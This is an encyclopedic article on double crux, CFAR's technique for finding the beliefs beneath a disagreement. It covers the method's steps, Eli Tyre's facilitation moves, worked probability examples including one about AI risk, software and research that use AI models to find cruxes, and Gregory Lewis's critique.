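# Double crux: a method for finding the beliefs behind a disagreement, and its use on AI risk

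## What double crux is and where it came from

Double crux is a conversation technique for two people who disagree. They set aside the disputed claim and look for a second claim they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the first if they turned out to be wrong about the second. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, developed the technique and was teaching it by 2016.

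Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, explained it that year in an essay for CFAR, using an argument about school uniforms. One person believes that middle school students should wear uniforms. Call this claim A. The other person believes that they should not. The first person's reason might be that uniforms smooth over class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Call this claim B. The second person thinks B is wishful. B is a double crux if it meets three conditions:

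- The two people disagree about B as well as about A.
- B is crucial to the first person's belief in A. If B turned out to be false, that would be enough to make this person give up A.
- Not-B is crucial to the second person's belief in not-A. If B turned out to be true, that would be enough to make this person accept A.

A crux for one person's belief A is another belief B such that changing their mind about B would change their mind about A. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. The wiki on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, gives a simple example in which two people disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One thinks there are crocodiles in it, the other thinks there are none, and each would switch sides if they changed their mind about the crocodiles.

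Many good reasons are not cruxes. Suppose someone likes uniforms because they blur class lines, but would still like them without that effect because they save parents money. Blurring class lines is then only a consideration, meaning something that raises or lowers confidence in A. A conjunctive crux is a set of beliefs that would change your mind about A only if several of them changed together. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien imagines a supporter of dress codes who thinks they reduce distraction and weaken social stratification, and who might drop the idea on seeing that neither effect occurs. The two beliefs form a conjunctive crux if losing only one of them would leave this person's mind unchanged.

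Sabien's two texts also set different requirements for B. In the essay, B being false must be enough to make the first person think A is false. Taken literally, this makes B a strict crux, meaning that you would give up A entirely without it, so the probability of A given not-B is zero. In the handbook, B only needs the potential to influence either person to change their mind. The looser wording suits another case that Sabien counts as a disagreement, where one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other 90%. Neither simply accepts or rejects the claim, so changing their minds means changing their credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that each assigns to it.

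### Why look for B at all

Sabien starts from the idea that people argue about their conclusions when the difference lies in whatever produced them. The essay compares a person to a black box that takes in data and puts out beliefs and behavior. When two people's outputs differ, they may repeat them at each other, louder each time, or each may decide that the other is stupid, biased or bad. They may also agree to disagree, which keeps the peace but teaches neither of them anything.

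Arguing to win makes this worse because it rewards concealment. An opponent who knows which of your beliefs supports your position knows which one to attack. In the handbook, Sabien describes someone who, perhaps without meaning to, buries the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the other side wastes its time refuting the ten that do not matter. Each person then spends most of their effort guessing at the structure of the other's beliefs while obscuring their own. This is inefficient, since each knows their own beliefs far better than the other does. Two people who both want the right answer can save this effort by telling each other which points would change their minds.

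Sabien counts finding B as the victory, even though nobody has yet found out whether B is true, because of the second and third conditions. The supporter of uniforms has said that if B is false, A is false. The opponent has said that if B is true, A is true. Each can also accept the other's statement, because the supporter already believes both A and B and the opponent already rejects both. They now agree on "if B, then A" and "if not-B, then not-A", so their remaining disagreement is about B, which is a question about what uniforms do to students.

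Double crux also works with credences. Suppose both people think A is 90% likely if B is true and 20% likely if B is false. The supporter thinks B is 80% likely, and the opponent thinks it is 10% likely. The supporter's credence in A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the opponent's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Their disagreement about A comes entirely from their disagreement about B, so evidence that moved their credences in B closer would also move their credences in A closer.

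B is most useful when it is more concrete and easier to check than A, but Sabien does not require this. If two people cannot test B, they can treat it as the new disagreement and look for a C beneath it, then a D, until they reach something they can research or test with an experiment.

The handbook's theoretical backing is Aumann's agreement theorem. In the plain version given by LessWrong's *Aumann's agreement theorem*, two Bayesians (reasoners who revise their probabilities exactly as probability theory requires) must assign equal probabilities if they share the same priors and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Real people update imperfectly, start from different assumptions and can only estimate what the other person believes, so the theorem gives them a reason to be curious about a lasting disagreement but doesn't guarantee that talking will end it. Sabien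 acknowledged the gap between the theorem and the technique, marking the chapter "preliminary/tentative" and noting that the attempt to cover disagreements of all kinds rested on informal theories and had not yet been formally studied.

### CFAR and the essay

Andrew Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, recalls founding the organization in Berkeley, California, between 2011 and 2012 with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. Its main product was a residential workshop of about four and a half days. CFAR took some of what it taught from academic psychology and some from outside practices such as Focusing, a method of attending to bodily feelings. But in a later workshop announcement, it listed double crux among the techniques it had developed "wholesale".

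No single person is named as the inventor of double crux. Sabien credited Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Critch, Eli Tyre and Salamon, along with Sabien's own work, with "notable experimentation" on how to carry out the technique. Sabien described the core concept as fairly settled and the execution as still in flux. CFAR had already reworked much of its curriculum because of the concept. The technique had also spread somewhat before anyone published a full account of it, since LessWrong listed a meetup in Moscow with a "double crux game" on January 8, 2016.

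The essay's date and title differ between copies. CFAR's *Updates Archive* lists it under November 28, 2016, as "Double Crux — A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement". A saved copy of LessWrong's old front page shows it there a day later under the same title. LessWrong's present copy is dated January 2, 2017, and titled "Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding". The essay must have been published before that date, because other LessWrong posts and comments linked to it as early as November 30, 2016. The newer title is arguably the better description, because Sabien counts agreement on the if-then statements as success even when the original disagreement remains.

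CFAR (2025) gives the organization's active years as 2012 to 2020. *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) counts about 1,900 people who had attended one of its longer programs, and lists double crux first among the concepts that CFAR spread through the rationalist and effective altruist communities. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.) In November 2025, CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022, with a mix of classic and new material, according to its *November 2025 workshop pilot program*. It now asks people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", and says this is because it does not want to look like the one canonical place for the subject.

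### What it asks of the two people

Sabien's essay sets out four prerequisites for double crux. The first is epistemic humility, the ability to consider that you might be the one who is wrong and to imagine what the world would be like if you were. The second is good faith, the assumption that other people came to their beliefs through causes you could understand, and that you might believe the same things if you had seen what they saw. The third is confidence that objective truth exists, and the fourth is curiosity about the truth, or at least about how the other person sees things. CFAR taught humility and good faith in lectures and left participants to absorb the other two largely from the atmosphere of the workshop.

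In the handbook, Sabien defends the assumption of good faith at length, using the analogy of a bag of marbles that are 70% black and 30% white. Many people who try to predict the next ten draws include a few whites because the result looks more realistic. Someone who guesses white three times in ten will be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time. Similarly, if most people argue in good faith, you will misjudge the fewest people by assuming good faith until you have clear evidence to the contrary. However, the analogy treats all mistakes as equally harmful, when trusting one manipulator can do more damage than wrongly suspecting several honest people.

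A commenter on Sabien's essay objected that the uniforms example doesn't meet the requirement of objective truth. Whether students "should" wear uniforms has no objectively true answer, the commenter argued, because it depends on what "should" means. A policy might benefit the students and still be bad for society by someone's definition of society. This seems right about the sentence as worded, but it is less of a problem for the method. Sabien claimed only that almost any well-defined question has an answer, and a badly defined question can be operationalized, that is, restated as a specific case, decision or observable prediction, which is an early step in CFAR's five-step procedure. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Eli Tyre, who has probably spent more time on the technique than anyone else, thinks that disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values.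 Tyre also thinks that people can often look for cruxes about values, since some observation might persuade a person to give up a value.

Sabien distinguishes two versions of the technique. In the strong version, both people know what double crux is and have explicitly agreed to use it. In the weak version, only one person knows the concept and tries to improve the conversation alone, possibly against open resistance. The weak version is harder because a request to discuss the underlying reasons for a belief can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. Sabien advises approaching the other person with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and going first by laying out your own reasons, showing what would prove them wrong, and visibly taking in what the other person says. Sabien warns that people can tell when someone is faking this to get at their weak points.

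As written, the four prerequisites apply to both versions, but Tyre thinks good faith and an interest in the truth make double crux much easier without being strictly necessary. In Tyre's experience, defensive or emotional people can still have a productive conversation if someone has the extra skills to steer it. In the comments under *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre adds that one person can do nearly all the parts alone, such as paraphrasing the other's view or checking whether a point is one of their own cruxes. The full back-and-forth search for a shared crux is much harder to do alone.

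### The disagreements it suits

CFAR's teachers never recommended double crux for every argument. In the handbook, Sabien gives time pressure, an unimportant question and a strained relationship as reasons not to use it. Tyre's ideal case is two people who have to make a real decision together and who both have strong gut feelings about it.

A commenter who signs as Dan from CFAR gives six examples of the core use of double crux. In the first three, two co-founders disagree about whether their startup should put most of its effort into improving the product, two housemates disagree about the music for their dinner party, and two effective altruists disagree about the relative value of working directly on a problem and earning money to donate. The others concern the public image of effective altruism, a posting norm on LessWrong, and whether to revive that site or build a new one. In all six,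 the people care about the answer because they or people they know will act on it. Each person is one of the other's better sources of information, since they can't look the answer up on Wikipedia. Probably neither began with a clear picture of their own reasoning. Shared goals are also implicit in the examples, though Dan does not list them as a condition. Both co-founders want the company to succeed, and both housemates want a good party.

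By this standard, school uniforms are a rather poor example. Two people who argue about them usually have no school to run, and they would learn more from research on the effects of uniforms than from either one's intuitions. A commenter on the handbook chapter compared one such conversation to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. The participants tried to think of a testable B when they should have opened a textbook. Tyre, however, thinks two people who know no economics and have opposite hunches about open borders are at a great starting point, even if both agree that a real decision would take a lot of research. The two views are compatible if the purpose of the conversation is to find out what to look up.

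In the essay's conclusion, Sabien gives existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, as an example of the complex and heavy topics that double crux could help people grapple with. Four days after the essay appeared on LessWrong, Salamon announced there that CFAR would focus on AI safety, on the view that bad collective reasoning was holding such work back more than a lack of supporters. Tyre also cares more about deep methods for disagreements among people who work on existential risk than about simple tools for everyone. These disagreements are much like Dan's examples, since people act on the answers and cannot look them up. They fit Tyre's ideal case less well, because two researchers who disagree about AI can often each work on their own plan.

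## How to run a double crux conversation

Sabien's handbook chapter breaks a double crux conversation into five steps: find a disagreement, operationalize it, seek double cruxes, "resonate", and repeat. Sabien's 2016 essay for CFAR ends with the same list, but Sabien warned there that it had gaps because it was meant to accompany an hour-long lecture and several practice exercises. Eli Tyre later described four moves that a facilitator (a third person who steers the conversation) can make in sequence. These moves give a better idea of what people say to each other, though the five steps work better as a checklist.

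### The five steps

Two people who are already arguing have a disagreement to work on. For people who need to find one for practice, CFAR's essay suggests giving everyone the same ten or fifteen open-ended questions and having them write down their answers before anyone speaks.

To operationalize a disagreement, people define their terms, pick a test case and talk about actions where possible. Two people who disagree about whether their colleague Steve should be more sociable can ask whether he should have said hello when he left the elevator yesterday. People can replace "Which is more important, research or advertising?" with a question about how to split the next $10,000. Using numbers also helps. In a story Sabien retells, Sherman Kent's analysts at the CIA in the 1950s had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, and Kent discovered that they had meant anything from 20%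 to 80%.

Some disagreements vanish at this point, which Sabien counts as a success. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre estimates that about half do, though this is less often than people think. Tyre also attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific. Both figures are one practitioner's impressions. Tyre takes it as a warning sign if two people agree on every fact and specific case but still feel differently about the question.

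Small differences in wording can determine whether B is useful. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose questions whose answers would shift the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be recovered by December 31. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The odds moved sharply when police arrested two suspects on October 25, and hardly at all when formal charges followed four days later. On the study's measure of such shifts, the first question scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002. A practical rule for someone choosing B is therefore to name the earliest thing they could learn that would change their mind.

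The handbook gives two ways to do the third step, seeking double cruxes. Each person can list their cruxes alone and then compare lists, or they can talk through what they believe, why, and what would change their minds. People often get stuck here because their position feels too basic to break down. CFAR's essay advises them to consider the effects they expect instead of the reasons behind their view. Someone who can't say why they like school uniforms can describe the better school they expect and notice which improvements they are picturing. It also helps to say a bold guess aloud. "Uniforms would halve bullying" may sound wrong as soon as you say it, but you may notice a related claim that you do believe, perhaps that uniforms would reduce the more open kinds of bullying.

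To "resonate", both people test B before relying on it. They spend some time imagining that B is true and then that it is false, and they watch for hesitation about the if-then statement. A supporter of uniforms might realize that blurring class lines was only a consideration for them, not a crux. Finding this out now could spare them a week of research on class divisions.

The pair then repeats the process, with B as the new disagreement. Tyre describes going down a chain of double cruxes, settling the claim at the bottom, and working back up to see whether the original belief has changed. If it hasn't, the crux was incomplete and the pair needs to add whatever was missing. Sabien thinks people who run out of time before finding a double crux have still made progress, because they will understand each other better.

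### Tyre's four moves

Tyre does not endorse following the five steps in order. Tyre regards them as an early attempt to name some helpful moves, and says that finding double cruxes in practice is much more complicated. In Tyre's experience, lists people make alone are useful, but people more often find double cruxes when one person checks whether a point the other has just made is also a crux for them. Sabien had already called the search for cruxes the weakest part of CFAR's teaching.

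*The Basic Double Crux pattern* includes this check in a routine for a facilitator and illustrates it with a deliberately silly example, in which Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea and Alex thinks more people should.

1. Check that you have understood the first person's point. Barbra says that tea causes cancer, and the facilitator repeats this back.
2. Check whether the point is a crux for that person. The facilitator asks whether Barbra would be fine with tea if it did not cause cancer, and Barbra would.
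3. Ask whether the second person believes the point. Alex thinks it is crazy.
4. Ask whether it is a crux for the second person too. Alex would turn against tea if it did cause cancer.

They now have a double crux, and the routine starts again with "tea causes cancer" as the new A.

In real conversations, people often answer one of these questions in a way that shows the claim is not a double crux. If Barbra would object to tea even if it were harmless, cancer is only one of her concerns, and the facilitator should ask about the others. If Alex agrees that tea causes cancer, they must disagree about something else. If Alex doubts that tea causes cancer but would keep drinking it even if it did, the claim is a crux only for Barbra.

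The first move is also harder than it looks. Most people talk around their point for several paragraphs, and the facilitator has to find a simple statement, or a very short story, that the speaker enthusiastically accepts as what they meant. Each move can take fifteen minutes, so Tyre also thinks of the four moves as phases of a conversation. The facilitator keeps track of the current phase and reminds people of it when they get lost. As a rough rule, Tyre starts with whoever is making the more positive claim, beyond the default.

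Starting from something that one person already believes also helps avoid what Tyre calls "pseudo-cruxes" in *A taxonomy of Cruxes*. These are claims that seem to matter but can't move the conversation forward. For example, almost any supporter of school uniforms would change their mind on learning that uniforms eat people. But no opponent thinks that they do, so the claim doesn't explain why the two disagree.

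### A worked example: Ana and Ben

In this invented example, Ana and Ben disagree about how likely it is that AI causes a catastrophe this century (A). Ana gives A a higher probability than Ben does, mainly because she thinks highly capable AI will have goals its developers cannot correct (B). Both give A a probability of 0.5 if B is true and 0.05 if B is false, but Ana thinks B is likely and Ben does not. The last row of the table changes one of Ben's numbers.

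| | Credence in B | A if B is true | A if B is false | Credence in A now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Ben, second version | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.055 |

Ana's credence in A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41, and Ben's is 0.095 by the same calculation. As in the earlier example with credences, settling B would bring them to the same credence in A, 0.5 if B is true and 0.05 if it is false. B is not a strict crux, because both would still give A some chance if B were false, but it is a double crux in the handbook's looser sense.

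In the second version, Ben puts A at only 0.1 if B is true. His credence in A is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, which is 0.355 below Ana's. Proof of B would leave Ana at 0.5 and Ben at 0.1, so they would be 0.4 apart, further than when they started. B is a crux for Ana but not a double crux, because accepting it would barely move Ben. It is easy to mistake B for a double crux because they disagree about it and because disproving it would bring both of them to 0.05. In Tyre's fourth move, the facilitator would have asked Ben what he would think about A if he came to believe B, and his answer would have revealed the mistake.

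The next question is why they expect such different results from B. Suppose Ben thinks people could probably contain an AI like this even if they couldn't correct its goals. Let C be the claim that they couldn't contain it. Ana takes C for granted, while Ben thinks it is about 11% likely. If both put A at 0.5 when B and C are both true and at 0.05 otherwise, Ben's estimate for A given B is 0.11 × 0.5 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 0.1. Persuading Ben of B alone would bring his estimate for A to 0.1, C alone would bring it to 0.095, and both together would bring it to 0.5. B and C are therefore a conjunctive crux for Ben, and he and Ana should talk about containment next.

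### Cruxes with several parts, and cruxes that only one person holds

Conjunctive cruxes with two parts are common, according to *A taxonomy of Cruxes*. For example, one person told Tyre they would sign up for cryonics (having your body frozen in the hope of later revival) if it cost around $50 a month and the people involved were the sort they wanted to be identified with. Cruxes with three parts are less common, and cruxes with ten are implausible because most people can't hold that many parts in their heads.

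Someone who says they would have to be wrong about a long list of things before changing their mind has probably missed a belief that many of the items depend on. Tyre suggests backing up and testing a short, even superficial, summary of the position before getting into its details. Another approach is to write down every consideration and deal with them one at a time. Tyre says this requires paper and a firm but gentle facilitator, because almost everyone tries to hop between considerations unless they can see that their other concerns will get a turn. Sabien's advice in CFAR's essay is more relaxed. If two people each have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to change their minds, he suggests they say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

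According to the essay, a pair can also work on only one person's cruxes, if those are clear and the other person is struggling. Some people, including a commenter under *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, make a habit of stating a view together with what would change it. Tyre approves of the habit but doesn't want it to replace the search for a shared crux, which can settle the question for both people. In the second version of the example, B would still be worth investigating if Ana and Ben expected to find strong evidence against it. But Ben should say beforehand that evidence for B won't change his mind.

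A crux only has to work in one direction. In one of Tyre's examples, a business owner would drop a project if they learned that it would bankrupt the company, but wouldn't approve it just because it was affordable. One direction is enough because a double crux only has to move each person away from their present view of A.

### Lists, facilitators, time and paper

Sabien recommends that people list their cruxes separately so that they don't anchor on each other's reasons. If Tyre's experience is typical, testing each other's points finds more double cruxes. A pair can do both by writing alone for ten minutes and then applying the four moves to each item.

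Tyre recommends a facilitator for practically every tricky conversation, because the participants need their working memory for the subject. Tyre also has beginners practice as facilitators first, so they learn to steer a conversation without also having to examine their own beliefs. Three people without an outside facilitator can use a variant from CFAR's essay, in which the least active person tries to work out how the other two are talking past each other and offers a translation. When three people all have a stake in the decision, Tyre would have two of them double crux first, then have one of those two double crux with the third. Tyre doesn't think the method can coordinate more than about six people.

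For real disagreements, Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. People spend most of that time dealing with defensiveness and the urge to stand up for something important, and translating between their ways of seeing the subject. They spend less of it finding cruxes. One commenter under *The Basic Double Crux pattern* found it extremely rare for everyone involved to be willing to make the effort. Tyre replied that people are more willing to spend four hours once they have seen the method work.

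Both Sabien and Tyre recommend writing things down. The page should show the current wording of A, B and anything beneath them. Anyone may propose a change, but the pair should always work from one clear statement. Otherwise a claim can shift a little each time someone defends it, and the pair may end up agreeing on a sentence that neither cares about.

### Signs that the conversation is failing

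Sometimes B just restates A. A commenter named Mark tried the four moves at one of Tyre's online sessions, in a disagreement about whether advertising is bad on balance. The crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are. It passed the test, because a different answer would have changed Mark's mind about advertising, but to Mark it felt "sideways" and no deeper than the original question. Mark thought it would have helped to find several cruxes and continue with the most substantive. A commenter on Sabien's chapter noted the extreme case, that A is always a double crux for itself. A useful B is one that the pair can investigate without first answering A.

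People may also refuse to imagine that they are wrong. A commenter called shminux thinks most attempts fail here. Someone asked "What if vaccines did cause autism?" will reply that the only study claiming so has been discredited, and someone who believes they do cause it will respond to the opposite question by describing a conspiracy. Tyre agrees that the question gets harder as tempers rise, and harder still in public, where admitting that B would matter can sound like endorsing B. Sharing your own cruxes first can help here too.

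A refusal can also mean that the question leaves something out. Tyre once asked a friend whether they would be more inclined to undo the recent wave of Black Lives Matter activity if its leaders were wrong about how to bring about change. The conversation drifted from the question twice. When Tyre gently pointed this out, they worked out together that the friend also valued the protests as an expression of pain, regardless of strategy, so the leaders' mistake would not have been a crux on its own.

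Two people can follow every step correctly and still learn nothing if neither knows the subject. If they could settle B by reading a textbook, they should write B down and go and read instead of talking further. Ana and Ben would reach this point as soon as their disagreement depended on what researchers have already measured about correcting AI systems.

The hardest mistake to notice is treating a belief that follows from A as a reason for A. Suppose Ana expects a catastrophe and has concluded, partly because of this, that AI companies neglect safety. That conclusion isn't why she believes A, but it looks like a crux because she might well lower her credence in A if she learned that the companies were careful. A commenter on Tyre's post drew this distinction and pointed out that her original evidence would still be there, and she would end up confused about where she had gone wrong. Asking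 "Which did I believe first?" usually reveals the mistake.

Such claims can still be useful. Tyre separates causal cruxes, which explain why you believe A, from evidential cruxes, which are observations that would show you that A is wrong. At one training session, a participant who thought that advertising destroys value agreed to reconsider if beer commercials turned out not to destroy value. Beer commercials were an especially strong example of the belief, though not the reason for it. Someone might change their mind only about beer commercials, so the pair has to go back and check whether that person's belief in A has changed too.

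### Software that looks for cruxes

Skilled facilitators are scarce, and several people have tried to replace them with AI. In January 2024, *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduced a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT language models to mediate between two people on Slack and Discord. Its developers built it during a residency run by Epistea and drew heavily on Tyre's four moves. In their example, two co-workers disagree about adopting a code of conduct. One thinks an unenforced code would backfire, while the other thinks it would improve the culture anyway, so the double crux might be whether such codes need enforcement. The bot left any negotiation over a solution to the users.

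The developers recommended the bot for people who were building something together, and advised against using it for conflicts of interest, personal ethics, or deeply technical or abstract topics. That advice would rule out Ana and Ben. They released the bot partly to find out whether it was useful, and asked users for feedback. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025, but the code is open and anyone can still run it.

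*Hackathon categories*, a list of project ideas for a 2025 hackathon on using AI to improve people's reasoning, describes a different design called "Crux Finder". It would interview each person separately, summarize where their views differ, guess at the reasons for the difference, and ask each of them to correct the draft, repeating until the summary stops changing. Private interviews might make it easier to admit what would change your mind, since your opponent isn't listening, but neither person can test the other's points as they come up.

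None of the nine projects the judges saw was a live version of this. The closest came from Tilman Bayer, who used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to extract double cruxes from a series of New York Times debates between the columnists Bret Stephens and Gail Collins. According to *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, Bayer found that the results held up well in informal checks. The organizer Austin Chen was unsure whether double cruxes were an important tool and noted that there was no working demo. Extraction from a transcript also skips the second and fourth moves, because nobody asks the columnists what would change their minds. *Finding cruxes in T3C* skips the same moves. It is a prototype for Talk to the City, a tool that makes reports from many speakers' statements, and it picks out the claims that divide a group most sharply. People can be sharply divided over a claim that is not a double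 crux, as Ana and Ben's second conversation showed.

In *Epistemics at Scale*, Goldhaber proposes giving each person an AI delegate briefed on their views. The delegates would search for cruxes for as long as it takes, then report back. Goldhaber has often tried double crux and finds that an hour is rarely enough. AI models can already use a similar procedure on their own disagreements. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told pairs of models that had given different answers to expert-level questions to look for the crux, and let either model adopt the other's answer. A weaker model judging the exchange picked the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the two models had to defend fixed positions. But Jiang and colleagues count any disputed premise or step as a crux, whether or not it would change either model's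 answer, and their questions have known answers.

A delegate would also need to know what would change its user's mind, and AI models have trouble predicting this even about themselves. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same events many times, including 59 college basketball games. They looked for factual questions on which the forecasts differed and which could have changed the conclusion, then compared these with the cruxes the models had named in advance. The two sets overlapped less than they would have if the cruxes had been shuffled between them at random. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many, and only comparing many forecasts gave a full set. Reber and colleagues tested mostly small models on their own reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a strong model that has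 interviewed a person at length. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, more capable models did name more informative questions. Still, the best of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight.

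## Does it work? The objections and the evidence

Less than a year after Sabien's essay came out, Gregory Lewis (2017) argued in *Contra double crux* that CFAR should stop trying to repair the technique and look for alternatives. Lewis, who had worked in public health, posted the piece on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. Sabien, Tyre and Dan from CFAR answered in the comments, often at length. Double crux already had a mixed reputation. Raemon had noted in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* that it had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, and one commenter on that post had tried it without success.

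### Beliefs with many supports

Lewis's main objection is that cruxes are rare on hard questions. People who have thought carefully about them usually have many reasons for their view, and no single reason decides it. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim and finds five independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds. The odds become 32 to 1, a credence of about 0.97. Removing any one piece would lower the odds to 16 to 1, or about 0.94, so none of the five is a crux.

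Lewis's example is the existence of God. Lewis finds the argument from evil (that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering) persuasive, but would stay fairly skeptical about God even if the argument failed. A believer who came to accept the argument might still decide that the other evidence favored God. Since a double crux must be a crux for both people, Lewis expected double cruxes to be far rarer than cruxes.

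Sabien replied that most people's beliefs aren't built this way. In Sabien's view, people seldom weigh the evidence carefully, and instead switch quite suddenly from disbelief to belief and collect further justifications afterward, partly because twenty reasons impress others more than one does. A belief may then rest mostly on one reason, even if the person can list nineteen more. Sabien pointed out that, if this is right, careful reasoners such as regular LessWrong readers should get less out of double crux than the average workshop participant.

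Lewis thought this made things worse for the technique. If cruxes are mostly a feature of badly supported beliefs, someone who finds one should be alarmed, and should check whether experts also think so much depends on it. Two people who settle B could both become more confident about A while giving B far too much weight. A commenter called Ozymandias also worried that double crux encourages people to reason in a single chain, where each step depends on the last, when weighing many separate arguments usually gives more accurate conclusions. The risk seems real, but people can't correct an overweighted belief until they notice it, and Lewis accepted that double crux might be useful for diagnosis.

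Tyre answered the main objection differently, by arguing that many reasons can depend on one assumption. Tyre believes that gravity accelerates falling objects at about 9.8 m/s² because of textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science. If the conversation turned out to be on the moon, all of these reasons would stop mattering at once, though each would still be sound. People rarely mention such assumptions because they take them for granted. In a real conversation about open borders, one person turned out to think that the policy would barely increase immigration, and the pair settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation. In another case, which Tyre partly fictionalized, someone accepted all the evidence about the harm from global warming but saw no point in cutting emissions, because they assumed things were already so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate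 intervention in the climate) would help.

So a long list of reasons doesn't rule out a crux, because the reasons, unlike the five pieces of evidence above, may not be independent. Tyre thinks this is more common than people expect, especially when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do, but admits that it may only seem common to someone who is looking for it. Lewis had a different sort of dispute in mind. In Lewis's experience, very able thinkers usually agree on which considerations matter and which way they point, but disagree about how much weight each deserves.

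### One-sided cruxes and partial ones

Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had bet money with Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Lewis thought that Shulman could lose and still have a generally favorable view of the institute. Tyre agreed that pairs often fail to find a double crux. Single cruxes are still very useful, as CFAR's class was already teaching by then. In Tyre's view, the advantage of a double crux is that the two people end up with the same understanding of the subject as well as the same answer.

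Lewis also thought that talk of "changing your mind" overemphasizes whether a credence is above or below 50%. The difference between 51% and certainty usually matters more than that between 49% and 51%, and Lewis felt closer to a doubter who leans slightly toward theism than to a convinced atheist. But if any shift in credence counts as a change of mind, every consideration is a crux and the word adds nothing. Dan replied that being a crux is a matter of degree. Dropping from 90% to 60% is a larger change of mind than dropping to 85%, and a smaller one than dropping to 10%. Dan thinks "crux" is a rough category, like "belief", and worth having because people find it easy to remember and use.

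Dan also said that a typical belief has many cruxes, which is hard to reconcile with Sabien's view that a belief has one dominant support. Lewis took the mismatch as evidence that CFAR's teachers had no shared concept. Lewis also noted that it matters in practice, because people need to know whether to keep looking after they find their first crux.

The two pictures may fit different kinds of belief. In Dan's main example, a woman wants to start a company that makes gizmos. She would drop the plan if gizmos cost too much to make, if nobody would buy them, or if she learned that several capable people had already tried and failed. A plan needs many things to go right, so it has many cruxes. Belief in God or in a scientific theory can survive the loss of one argument because the others still support it. This would explain why CFAR's staff, who mostly describe practical decisions, see cruxes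 everywhere, while Lewis, who mostly describes philosophy, hardly sees any.

### A test for claimed cruxes

Lewis proposed a way to check whether the things people call cruxes really are cruxes. A person's credence in A should equal

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B).

If B is a strict crux, P(A given not-B) is zero and the second term disappears. P(A given B) can be at most 1, so the credence in A cannot be higher than the credence in B. Lewis's example is someone who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, names "it would cause a recession" as the crux, and is only 60% sure that it would. That leaves a 40% chance of no recession, so if the recession is a strict crux, this person should also see at least a 40% chance that raising taxes isn't bad.

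The rule only holds for strict cruxes. Someone might give B a credence of 0.6, and A a credence of 0.95 if B is true and 0.4 if B is false. Their credence in A is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73. If they stopped believing B, they would go from believing A to doubting it, so B is a crux in the ordinary sense. Yet their credences are consistent, even though their credence in A is higher than their credence in B.

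A looser version of the test allows for this by counting B as a crux if giving it up would lower the credence in A to 0.5 or less. The credence in A can then be at most P(B) + 0.5 × P(not-B), which is halfway between the credence in B and certainty. If the credence in B is 0.6, the limit is 0.8. The tax example still fails, because the credence in A could only reach 0.9 if it were at least 0.75 without the recession. Someone with those credences has other objections to the tax and would still oppose it.

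Earlier in the thread, Lewis had suggested asking very able reasoners for their credence in a belief and in the main considerations behind it, and had predicted that the belief would fairly often get a higher credence than the weakest consideration. Dan replied that CFAR couldn't collect such data just then, and wasn't sure the prediction was wrong. Lewis later offered CFAR five-to-one odds, in its favor, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by CFAR alumni, or by other careful reasoners who knew how to look for cruxes, would break the strict rule. Nobody in the thread reported running the test. A win for Lewis would have shown that people don't use strict cruxes, which Dan had more or less granted already by calling cruxes a matter of degree. Testing the halfway limit would tell us more, because a claim that breaks it isn't a crux even in the ordinary sense.

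### Whether the good habits do the work

*Musings on Double Crux* lists a great many skills that productive disagreement depends on, including noticing that you are arguing to win, letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and turning vague beliefs into predictions. Lewis argued that two people who have most of these skills will have a good conversation whatever method they use, so it isn't clear what looking for a double crux adds. He suspected that defenders of double crux were crediting the method with what the skills achieved.

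Sabien accepted that the habits matter most, and argued that double crux is a good way to teach them. Sabien wrote that people breathe oddly if they know an experiment is about breathing, but normally if they think it is about arithmetic. Similarly, Sabien had found that telling people to follow good norms of discussion didn't work, but having them look for cruxes did. Tyre also thought that most of the value came from using individual techniques in ordinary conversations, such as asking yourself what would change your mind. Tyre thought the workshop class was most valuable for spreading the term "crux" among alumni.

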